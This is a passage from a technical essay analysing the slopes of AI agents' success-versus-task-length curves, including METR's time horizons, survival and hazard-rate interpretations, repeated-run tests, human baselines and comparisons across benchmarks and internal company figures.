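Two models that included task difficulties, when used to calculate marginal horizons, had therefore moved METR's figures in opposite directions. Barry's best guess was that the difference came from the tasks without measured human times, for which experts had guessed how long a person would take. Moss used a single spread for all tasks, so noise in those guesses counted as uneven difficulty for the AI. Barry treated the two groups separately and calculated horizons using only the tasks with measured times. Moss agreed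 that this could explain the shorter marginal horizons.

Uneven task difficulty may not fully explain the gap between Moss's two horizons for Opus 4.5, which differ by a factor of 22. With a difficulty spread of 4.7 and the same single-task slope for every task, the marginal 80 percent horizon is at most about 3.7 times shorter than the typical one, however steep the slope. Moss's model also lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones. This may account for some of the remaining gap, because agents still fail tasks that separate them poorly, even when those tasks are short.

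Barry's result is the more believable of the two because it keeps the guessed times separate and stays close to the success rates METR observed. Moss also doubted the low figures, writing in the post that an 80 percent horizon of roughly six minutes for the best models sounds rather short compared with Moss's experience using them. In the discussion, Moss added that the public data have only one human time per task, too little to separate errors in the times from real differences in difficulty. Any attempt would depend mostly on the model's assumptions, and Moss thought that was true of 80 percent horizons in general.

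## What the slope says about failure as a task goes on

An agent's success curve falls with task length much as a survival curve in medicine falls with time since diagnosis, and several researchers have interpreted it as a survival curve. On this reading, an agent may fail at any moment during a task, and the curve gives the chance that it has not failed after a certain amount of work. The slope then reflects the hazard, which is the rate at which the agent fails at a given point if it has not failed before.

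Whether the hazard rises or falls during a task affects when a supervisor should check an agent's work. If it falls, an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first, and early checks are the most useful. If it rises, perhaps because mistakes accumulate, the later work needs more checking.

The survival reading goes somewhat beyond the data. It measures time by how long a task takes a human, rather than how long the agent works on it. METR also scores only the finished work, so its scores don't show when a run went wrong.

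### A constant hazard gives a half-life

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this assumption explains METR's original results about as well as the logistic curve does.

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate λ per minute of human time. To survive two hours of work, it has to survive one hour and then another, with the same chance each time. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, and the curve is

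S(t) = e^(−λt)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. Setting S(t) to 0.5 and to 0.8 gives the two horizons:

h = ln(2)/λ = 0.693/λ

t₈₀ = ln(1.25)/λ = 0.223/λ

Dividing h by t₈₀ cancels λ and leaves a horizon gap of 3.1 for every agent.

The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't produce two days' work just by doing it twice. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

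Ord proposes that a task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. The subtasks don't have to be equal, as long as the chance of getting through a stretch of work depends on how long it takes a person. If this is right, it suggests that agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

The evidence for the model was fairly informal. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted roughly as well overall as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a half-life of 59 minutes implies an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He called for a formal statistical comparison.

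Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, later tested the same law on 50 mathematical programming puzzles. They averaged the results over groups of problems and plotted the logarithm of the success rate against human time, which should give a straight line if the hazard is constant. Across the 22 model configurations with the best coverage, the line explained a median of 92 percent of the variation between groups. They call this moderate support. But averaging hides differences between problems of similar length, and those differences are the main difficulty with the survival reading.

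One of Ord's conclusions doesn't require a constant hazard. In the web version of the essay, Ord points out that dividing the hazard by the same factor at every point in a task multiplies every horizon by that factor, and that nothing else does. So if the 50 and 80 percent horizons both double every seven months, the survival reading implies that the hazard at every point in a task halves every seven months.

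### Why shallow curves suggested a falling hazard

A gap of 3.1 corresponds to a slope of 1.22 on METR's logistic curve, and most agents have shallower slopes. Even in Zhao's fits, which leave out METR's old penalty, the strong models have gaps of 3.5 to 9.8.

Survival analysts often use the Weibull curve when a hazard may change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, which gives Ord's curve. It rises when κ is above 1, as it does with a part that wears out, and falls when κ is below 1. At a κ of 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by 24 percent each time the work completed doubles. The table compares the curve for a κ of 0.6 with the constant-hazard curve for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour.

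| Human time | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

The curve with the falling hazard is the shallower one, as if agents that survive the early part of a task rarely fail later.

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in a January blog post, *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. The paradox is that whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people but don't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because they are better at suppressing errors in their cells. Hamilton wanted to know whether AI models also become more resistant to failure as tasks get longer.

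Every model had a κ below 1. The leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9, while people, fitted in the same way, had a κ of about 0.37. A κ of 0.9 implies a horizon gap of 3.5 and a κ of 0.6 implies 6.6, which agree well with the gaps METR's curves usually show. More capable models had much lower hazards overall, but κ was not clearly related to capability. Hamilton took the low values to mean that agents don't accumulate errors but get better as they go, though he warned that the estimates come from limited data.

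The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well. Hamilton found that the Weibull fit better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. In Barry's cross-validation for METR, the two predicted results on unseen task families similarly well. But the choice of curve makes little difference to whether the hazard falls, because a logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less has a falling hazard too. With a slope of 1 and a 50 percent horizon of one hour, the hazard is 1.7 percent per minute at the start of a task, 0.8 percent after an hour and 0.3 percent after four hours.

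Ord changed his mind within weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. He put κ near 0.6 for most models and noted that it had hardly changed as models improved.

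He expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low κ because its 50 percent horizon was excellent and its 80 percent horizon only average. He was puzzled to find that the estimate was similar to other models'. Part of the explanation may be that METR's fit, rather than the agent, produced the wide gap between the two horizons. Zhao's fit to the same suite gives Opus 4.5 a gap of 4.0 instead of 10.7, which would match an ordinary κ of about 0.8.

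The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than Ord took it to be. The models attempted largely the same tasks, so anything about the tasks that makes the hazard appear to fall will do so for all of the models.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Zhao objected in November 2026 that the curve compares different tasks rather than following an agent through a single task, and that tasks of the same length are not equally hard.

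Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent and half are easy. The agent's half-life is 15 minutes on the hard tasks and four hours on the easy ones, and its hazard stays constant throughout each task. Someone who sees only the pooled success rates and treats them as a survival curve would calculate the hazards in the last column.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks | Pooled hazard per minute |
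|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.5% |
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 1.8% |
| 30 minutes | 25% | 92% | 58% | 1.2% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 0.3% |

The pooled hazard falls about eightfold in two hours, although the hazard on each task is constant. It falls because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early. Hard tasks make up half of the tasks at the start but only 7 percent of those the agent has not failed after an hour, so from then on the pooled hazard is close to the hazard on easy tasks.

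This agent has a 50 percent horizon of 45 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 10 minutes. The gap is a factor of 4.5, and a Weibull curve through both points has a κ of 0.75, in the middle of Hamilton's range for leading models. Zhao simulated a constant hazard on each task with a wider mixture of difficulties, and the fitted κ was 0.53.

Demographers have known about this effect for decades, and Ord described it in a footnote to the 2025 paper. The 2026 post does not discuss it.

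In Zhao's model, the hazard has the same Weibull shape, k, within every task, but its scale varies between tasks. (The κ of the earlier fits describes the pooled curve, while k describes a single task.) Zhao proves that a logistic success curve with slope β can arise from any k greater than or equal to β, but not from a smaller k. With the common slope of 0.84, the hazard within tasks could be falling slightly (k = 0.84), constant (k = 1) or rising steeply (k = 2). A suitable mixture of tasks gives the same curve in each case, so measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish between them.

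The slope therefore sets only a lower bound on k, and a shallower slope makes that bound smaller. Opus 4.6's own slope of 0.59 rules out fewer values of k than the common slope does. A Weibull fit has the same weakness, since a pooled κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6.

If the success curve is exactly logistic, a slope above 1, meaning a horizon gap below four, would exclude a constant hazard and leave only rising ones. But if every task had the same constant hazard, the curve would be Ord's exponential, and a logistic curve fitted to it would also have a slope above 1. The slopes of 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5 on TH1.0 are therefore weak evidence of a rising hazard.

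### What a second run adds

Repeated runs can distinguish cases that the success curve can't. If the hazard is constant throughout a task, the chance of passing a one-hour task in both of two runs should equal the chance of passing a two-hour task in one run, provided the tasks are equally hard per minute, because the agent faces the same total risk.

This remains true when hard and easy tasks are mixed. In the example above, two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed 6 percent of the time if the task is hard and 84 percent of the time if it is easy. The average is 45 percent, which equals the single-run success rate on one-hour tasks.

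If the hazard rises during a task, an agent that gets through the first hour is more likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first. Two one-hour runs are therefore more likely to both succeed than one two-hour run is to succeed, and the chance that both succeed equals the chance of success on a single task shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the equivalent single task is longer than two hours. In Zhao's model, the equivalent task is 2^(1/k) times as long as each run, or 1/k doublings. That is about 1.4 times as long when k is 2 and four times as long when k is 0.5.

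One can estimate k by plotting the chance of a single success and the chance of two successes against human time on a logarithmic scale. The two curves have the same shape, and the horizontal distance between them, called the shift, is 1/k doublings. A shift below one doubling points to a rising hazard, and a shift above one to a falling hazard. This relationship doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. Zhao proves that if the average hazard up to each point in a task never increases, the shift is at least one doubling at every length.

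### METR's runs reanalysed

Zhao applied this to METR's public data, with 33 models on TH1.0 and 20 on TH1.1. The table covers strong models, meaning those with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's fits. It gives each shift in doublings, with a 95 percent bootstrap interval. These estimates use only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together might share a fault, and the resulting agreement would look like a rising hazard. A dash means Zhao's results for strong models include no such estimate.

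| Agent | Shift on TH1.0 | Shift on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

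On TH1.1, GPT-5 is about as likely to pass a one-hour task twice in two attempts as to pass a task of an hour and 22 minutes in one. With a constant hazard, the longer task would be two hours long.

None of the models has an interval entirely above one, so the repeated runs show no sign of the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord inferred. For the weaker models, this is only a lack of evidence. For the strong models on TH1.0, all five intervals lie below one, which is evidence against both a falling and a constant hazard. On TH1.1, three of the five do. If pairs from the same batch are included, nine of the ten strong models on TH1.1 have intervals below one.

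The TH1.1 result depends on where the human times came from. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten strong models had an interval below one. When only tasks with estimated times were kept, none of the six models with enough data had one either. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved. Across all eligible models, the median shift was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times, which is almost what a constant hazard would give. The sets of models differ somewhat, but each kind of task gives a larger shift alone than the two give combined, so some of the apparent rise may come from combining them.

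TH1.0 holds up better, since three of five strong models still have slopes below one when only measured human times are used. But Zhao did not split the different-batch analysis, which gives the clearest TH1.0 result, by the source of the human times.

Random errors in measured times would normally make the shift too large, so they are unlikely to have created the low values. Zhao's other assumptions could fail in either direction:

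- Runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. On TH1.0, a leftover correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 between runs, depending on the model, would be enough to raise a strong model's shift to one. On TH1.1, 0.26 to 0.65 would be enough. Comparing different batches does not remove a correlation that all batches share.
- The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, and the pooled curve is logistic. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes is evidence against a logistic curve.
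- The number of runs per task is unrelated to how hard the task is. In Zhao's invented examples, violating this turned a true shift of 1 into 1.14 or 1.73.
- The mix of task sources doesn't change with length in a way that distorts the curves. Here the examples turned a true shift of 0.5 into 0.32 or 0.70.

Zhao's only available check on the statistical model was to estimate the shift again from the chance that three runs all succeed. The two estimates differed significantly for five of 20 AI models on TH1.1 and three of 31 on TH1.0, but for only one of the strong models. The intervals are also not corrected for the number of models tested, and results from five models that attempted the same tasks are not independent confirmations.

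### Observing one task at several lengths

Even a reliable shift below one would not prove that the hazard rises within a task. That conclusion would follow only if a one-hour task behaved like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data can't test this assumption because they never include the same task at two lengths.

If an agent always passes or always fails a given task, its second run succeeds whenever its first does, so its shift is zero and its k is infinite. On the survival reading, an infinite k means that the agent has no chance of failing up to some point in each task and is then certain to fail. But the agent may lack a skill that the task requires, in which case it was bound to fail from the first minute. Zhao accepts that a k above 1 may mean only that difficulty grows faster than in proportion to human time. Strong agreement between runs points to uneven difficulty, but on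 the survival reading the same agreement points to a rising hazard.

Controlled experiments can do better because they fix the difficulty of each step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. Each turn was equally simple, yet accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The more errors the researchers inserted into the record of the models' earlier answers, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. The inserted errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reason before answering.

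The hazard concerns agents that have not yet failed, so the most relevant result comes from the condition with a fully correct record. There, smaller models still got worse by turn 100, but models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect. Past errors can add to the risk only where a mistake doesn't immediately ruin the task.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured hazards directly on a 400-step bookkeeping task. The small model Qwen3-8B had to count records, copy and add their contents, and flag any record it had seen before. Its hazard of misjudging whether a record was a duplicate rose from 0.2 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second. It never miscounted, and its hazard of making an error in processing the current record stayed roughly level. It also got no worse at spotting records repeated after only 5 or 40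 steps. The extra errors were missed repeats of older records and false alarms on new ones. The experiment can't show whether these came from the longer context, the growing number of records to remember or how far the task had run.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, varied the length of repetitive tasks such as replacing letters or adding long numbers. For all 19 combinations of model and task, success fell faster than it would at a constant error rate. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can't explain this, because it would make success fall more slowly. But they scored complete answers, so the results don't show whether the error rate rises as the model works through a string or is higher from the start when the string is long.

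*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) is harder to use. A constant error rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, yet average accuracy per step dropped from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. The later figure includes steps taken after a first mistake, so it isn't a hazard rate. The paper's projections are also unreliable. A success rate of 61 percent per step compounds to 2 percent over eight steps, not the 42 percent Mittal gives.

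These tasks are far more repetitive than METR's, and most give an agent little chance to test its work and fix mistakes. On a software project, understanding the problem may be the riskiest part, and the risk of failing at any given moment could well fall afterwards.

To test whether the hazard changes as a task goes on, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on nested portions of it. For instance, researchers could choose long projects with checkpoints after one, two and four hours of human work. If an agent reaches a project's one-hour checkpoint in 80 percent of runs, a constant hazard predicts 64 percent at two hours and 41 percent at four. Higher figures would indicate a falling hazard. Lower figures would indicate a rising one, but perhaps only because the later hours contain harder work. To check, researchers could start some runs at the two-hour checkpoint, with the earlier work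 already done correctly. If the agent does much better from there than in runs where it reached the checkpoint itself, its own long history was causing failures, and if it does no better, the later work is harder. Zhao also suggests planting errors in the earlier work to measure how often agents notice and recover.

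## Comparing slopes between agents, people and kinds of work

A fair comparison of two slopes needs the same tasks, the same source of human times and the same fitting method on both sides. The source of human times is the easiest to overlook. For example, METR's July 2025 domain study included Mock AIME, a practice version of a 15-question American mathematics contest. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then divided each time by the share of strong contestants likely to solve the question, from 98 percent on the first to 10 percent on the last. This widened the range of times from a factor of 5 to a factor of 49. On a logarithmic scale, the new range is 2.4 times as wide, so the same AI results would give a slope about 2.4 times shallower.

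The comparison also needs a confidence interval for the difference between the slopes. A good way to estimate it is to resample the tasks thousands of times, refit both agents' curves to each resample, and record the difference in slopes. This is better than checking whether the two separate intervals overlap, which ignores the error that agents share when they attempt the same tasks. If each slope has a standard error of 0.15 and the errors are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference is plus or minus 0.42. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is plus or minus 0.29.

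### Agents of similar ability

Agents with similar 50 percent horizons can have quite different gaps. Grok 4's 50 percent horizon, which tdo relayed as 110 minutes, is between those of o3 and GPT-5. A commenter on the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculated gaps of 4.4 for o3, 7.1 for Grok 4 and 5.2 for GPT-5. METR's rounded horizons give slightly different gaps. Because Grok 4's gap is larger than o3's, its 80 percent horizon is shorter, about 15 minutes against 20, even though its 50 percent horizon is longer.

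The same list gives a rough idea of the noise. It includes four versions of GPT-4, which should behave similarly, and their gaps are 4.3, 4.5, 5.5 and 5.9. The corresponding slopes have a standard deviation of 0.08. The slopes of all 12 OpenAI models on the list, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, average 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so versions of one model vary nearly as much as models released years apart. Some of the variation between versions may be real, but a difference of one or two in the gap is weak evidence that two agents differ. This is consistent with the better predictions from a common slope.

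Claude Opus 4.5 has the widest gap in the commenter's data, at 10.6, and its slope of 0.59 is 2.9 standard deviations below the OpenAI average. Next are DeepSeek-R1-0528, with a gap of 8.5 and a slope of 0.65 (2.3 standard deviations below), and Grok 4, with a gap of 7.1 and a slope of 0.71 (1.7 below). These distances exaggerate how unusual the models are, because the commenter chose them for having the widest gaps. Opus 4.5's gap also depends on the fit, and Zhao's reanalysis of the same suite puts it at 4.0.

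DeepSeek's wide gap may have more to do with the tasks than the model. Its 80 percent horizon of 4 minutes and 50 percent horizon of 32 minutes span most of the range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises. Any agent whose success falls from 80 to 50 percent across that range will have a wide gap.

A real difference in slope may also reflect what a developer trained its model to do. *How to game the METR plot* points out that TH1.0 has only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of 2025, so solving one or two more noticeably lengthens a model's horizon. Most of the 14 are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning tasks, and OpenAI has said that it targeted these skills in its Codex models. Extra training on long tasks of this kind would flatten a model's curve without making the model more erratic.

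The post's author and the commenter also disagreed about whether slopes are getting shallower over time. The post's author found a statistically significant trend among OpenAI's models (p of about 0.04, one-sided test), but across all companies the trend became significant only with Opus 4.5. Because that model's slope is so uncertain, the trend across companies is not well established.

### The human success curve

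People also fail more often on longer tasks, but in the available fits their success falls more gradually than that of leading models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's fit to the results of the people METR timed, which has a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.38 per doubling, or 0.55 as β. That implies an 80 percent horizon of about eight minutes. The 12.5-fold gap between the two horizons is wider than that of any 2025 model in METR's TH1.0 figures. Hamilton's Weibull fits also gave people a shallower curve than the leading models.

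Treating a shallow slope as a sign of erratic work would imply that experienced engineers are more erratic than GPT-5. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the data can't support it because METR's repeated human attempts at a task come from different people. Measuring a person's consistency would require the same person to attempt the same task several times, and people remember what they did the first time.

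Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are in cybersecurity and half in machine learning. A security specialist always passes the security tasks and always fails the machine-learning tasks, and a machine-learning specialist does the reverse. If METR assigned tasks to them at random, each task would have a 50 percent success rate, as if the outcome depended on luck, even though both specialists are perfectly predictable.

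Other features of the human data distort the slope too:

- Someone who gives up on a long task, or runs out of paid time, counts as failing even if another day would have been enough. Failures like this are likelier on long tasks and make the human curve too steep.
- A task's human time comes only from successful attempts. If one person in four solves a task and takes an hour, the three failures count as failures on a one-hour task, though most people would need much longer. This makes difficult tasks look short and tends to make the curve too shallow.
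- The people who succeed at one task may not be the people who succeed at another, so times for different tasks can reflect different levels of skill.

METR does not treat the human curve as a measure of what people can do, and the human slope could be too steep or too shallow.

### The point where the two curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless proposes using this curve as a yardstick. A horizon at a fixed success rate holds agents to the same standard on every task, although people also do worse on long ones. The post instead measures the longest task on which an agent is at least as likely to succeed as METR's human participants. That is the human time at which the two success curves cross:

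ln(t) = (β₁ × ln(h₁) − β₂ × ln(h₂)) / (β₁ − β₂)

Here β₁ and h₁ are the agent's slope and 50 percent horizon, and β₂ and h₂ are the same values for people. GPT-5's curve crosses the human curve at about four and a half hours, where both predict success on roughly 36 percent of attempts. GPT-5 does better on shorter tasks and people do better on longer ones. Horizons measured by this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

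The formula divides by the difference between the slopes, so when the slopes are close, a small change in either one moves the crossing point a long way. METR's fit gives slopes of 0.40 per doubling for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for people, which puts the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. The post warns against reading much into that figure. It also tries a hypothetical human curve with 50 percent success on 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22 percent that METR's fit predicts. The last row of the table replaces METR's curve for the model with one based on Zhao's fit. That row mixes two fitting methods, so it is only an illustration.

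| Curve for Opus 4.5 | Human success at 16 hours | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| METR's fit | 22% | 844,000 years |
| METR's fit | 50% | 36 minutes |
| Zhao's fit | 22% | about 3 hours |

These crossing points between agents and people depend almost entirely on small differences between uncertain slopes. The fast doubling time has the same weakness, because the crossing point rises sharply as an agent's slope approaches the human one, even if the agent's success rates change little. A more robust comparison would give agents and people the same tasks in each range of lengths, give the people proper incentives and enough time to finish, and report both success rates.

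### Slopes for other kinds of work

METR's domain study shows how much the slope depends on whether human time measures difficulty well. LiveCodeBench's programming problems give a steeper slope than METR's own suite, and METR suspects this is because the hard LiveCodeBench problems need better ideas as well as more time.

Questions about videos are at the other extreme. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent correctly for videos under two minutes and 67 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths in these two groups are one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.2. METR then tested whether the relationship was stronger when irrelevant footage was excluded from the length, using GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by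 0.9 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. This corresponds to a slope of 0.05 in log-odds.

The curve for video questions is flat because a question about a long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a short video, so the flatness doesn't show that models are erratic at watching videos. Video length also doesn't measure how long a person would need to answer, since a person can skip ahead. METR found a similar problem with SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

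*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap than METR does. The best models in the paper have a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 40 minutes, a threefold gap that corresponds to a slope of about 1.26. The data combine METR's original suite with software fixes from SWE-bench Verified, machine-learning contests from MLE-bench and professional tasks from GDPval, which covers 44 occupations.

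The smaller gap comes at least partly from how they get human times. They first estimate each task's difficulty from which AI models pass it, using a statistical model similar to Nguyen and Fithian's. They then use METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into human time, with each extra unit of difficulty multiplying the time by 2.26. A one-hour task therefore gets a longer time if most AI models fail it and a shorter time if most pass it. This removes much of the uneven difficulty that flattens METR's curves.

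Liu and colleagues also reduce METR's repeated runs to one result per model and task, counting a pass if at least half the runs succeed. With eight runs, a model that has a 70 percent chance of success on each run would pass 94 percent of the time. This removes most of the variation between runs before they fit the curve. Their method is useful for estimating how long untimed tasks would take people, but its slope is steeper partly because of how it processes the data.

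The 80 percent horizons also vary between the benchmarks. They are 20 minutes on GDPval, 44 on SWE-bench Verified, 54 on METR's suite and about 66 on MLE-bench. GDPval has the shallowest success curve. Its discrimination, which measures how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones, is 1.10, compared with 3.92 for METR's tasks. If each unit of difficulty multiplies task length by 2.26, those figures correspond to slopes of about 1.3 and 4.8. Professional work may be less predictable, but GDPval's marking was also less exact. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without seeing an expert's answer, and a score of 4 counted as success.

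### Office tasks rated by workers

The shallowest curves for ordinary work come from Mertens and colleagues, whose study covers more than 6,600 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. They used GPT-5 to write short, self-contained examples of the tasks and gave these to 41 language models. Workers with experience in the occupation rated 60,845 answers and estimated how long each task would take a person. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

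When a task takes ten times as long, the log-odds of acceptance fall by only 0.27 (β = 0.12), which would lower a 60 percent success rate to about 53 percent. For the leading models, the 80 percent horizon never exceeded about five minutes. But their fitted slope of 0.31 per tenfold increase makes the 50 percent horizon more than 30,000 times longer, which is over a year of full-time work and far beyond nearly all the tasks in the study. At slopes this shallow, neither horizon is a helpful summary, so it is better to report the success rate at a few task lengths.

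Slopes also vary between types of job. The table gives a selection, with positive numbers meaning that success falls as tasks get longer.

| Job family | Slope per tenfold increase | Standard error | Slope (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
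| Legal | −0.07 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Mertens and colleagues say that the slopes differ sharply, but not every difference in the table is clear. If the raters in each group are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference in slope between computer and healthcare work is 0.05 to 0.41. For computer and legal work it is −0.05 to 0.77, which includes zero, so the two slopes could be equal.

Subject matter can't explain most of the difference from METR's results, because even the computer and mathematical tasks have a slope of 0.13, less than a sixth of METR's average of 0.87. Errors in the reported times are also an unlikely explanation. METR's average slope for individual agents is about 2.0 per tenfold increase in task time, nearly twice the slope that Mertens and colleagues used in their simulations. The errors would therefore have to be even larger than the factor of 5.5 that they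 considered implausible.

The simulations included errors in the times but not in the ratings. Mertens and colleagues think noise in the ratings is unlikely to bias their results much, but random mistakes in yes-or-no verdicts also flatten a curve. If raters reversed a fifth of their verdicts at random, a drop from 60 to 50 percent would appear as a drop from 56 to 50 percent.

The format of the examples may matter more. Each one had to fit in roughly 150 words, include everything the model needed and allow an answer of at most 700 words. Real jobs can be long because people have to search through files, wait for colleagues and fix earlier mistakes, and a short written scenario leaves most of that out. A 20-hour task in this format may therefore not be much longer for the model than a two-hour one. The flat curve on these scenarios doesn't show that models would do as well over 20 hours of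 work as over two.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. Drawing on OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Naam compares the companies' internal 80 percent horizons with METR-style horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. An extrapolation for the best models of September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

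OpenAI's success rates make the 12-minute figure plausible. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help. In March the rates were 23 and 13 percent. Tasks in the second band are twice as long as those in the first, so each month's pair of rates determines a slope and both horizons.

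| Month | Slope (β) | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.0 | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

On these figures, the 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. This agrees with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon is growing slowly. But the calculation extends a line through two points to tasks much shorter than either. If the October rates were 48 and 33 percent, the 80 percent horizon would be 34 minutes, and if they were 44 and 37 percent, it would be under four minutes.

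Naam's benchmark figure of 26.7 hours is also uncertain, because METR did not measure it. The longest 80 percent horizon among METR's TH1.1 figures above is about three hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Comparing 80 percent horizons also makes the contrast larger than comparing 50 percent horizons would, because a shallower curve on real work lowers the 80 percent horizon more.

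The human times probably also differ, since METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, its time for the same task would be much shorter. In METR's test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. A difference that large would reduce the ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

The definition of success also differs. OpenAI counts tasks completed without human intervention, and a researcher may step in because the instructions were unclear or the plan has changed. The slope also depends on the mix of work, because combining very different jobs flattens the curve and shortens the 80 percent horizon. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but fail three quarters of those that involve writing code to run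 models for users. On the October slope, a task would have to become almost 40 times longer to cause the same drop.

Naam is probably right that agents' horizons are shorter on everyday research than on benchmarks. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can score, and METR also expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field. But the ratios of 33 and above don't reliably measure that difference, because much of their size may come from the extrapolation and the human times.

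An agent with a short 80 percent horizon can also succeed at some much longer tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October curve has an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, but it still predicts success on about one in six tasks of 24 working hours. The rate could be much higher for tasks that researchers choose because they are well defined.

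## Judging the uncertainty of horizons at 80 percent and above

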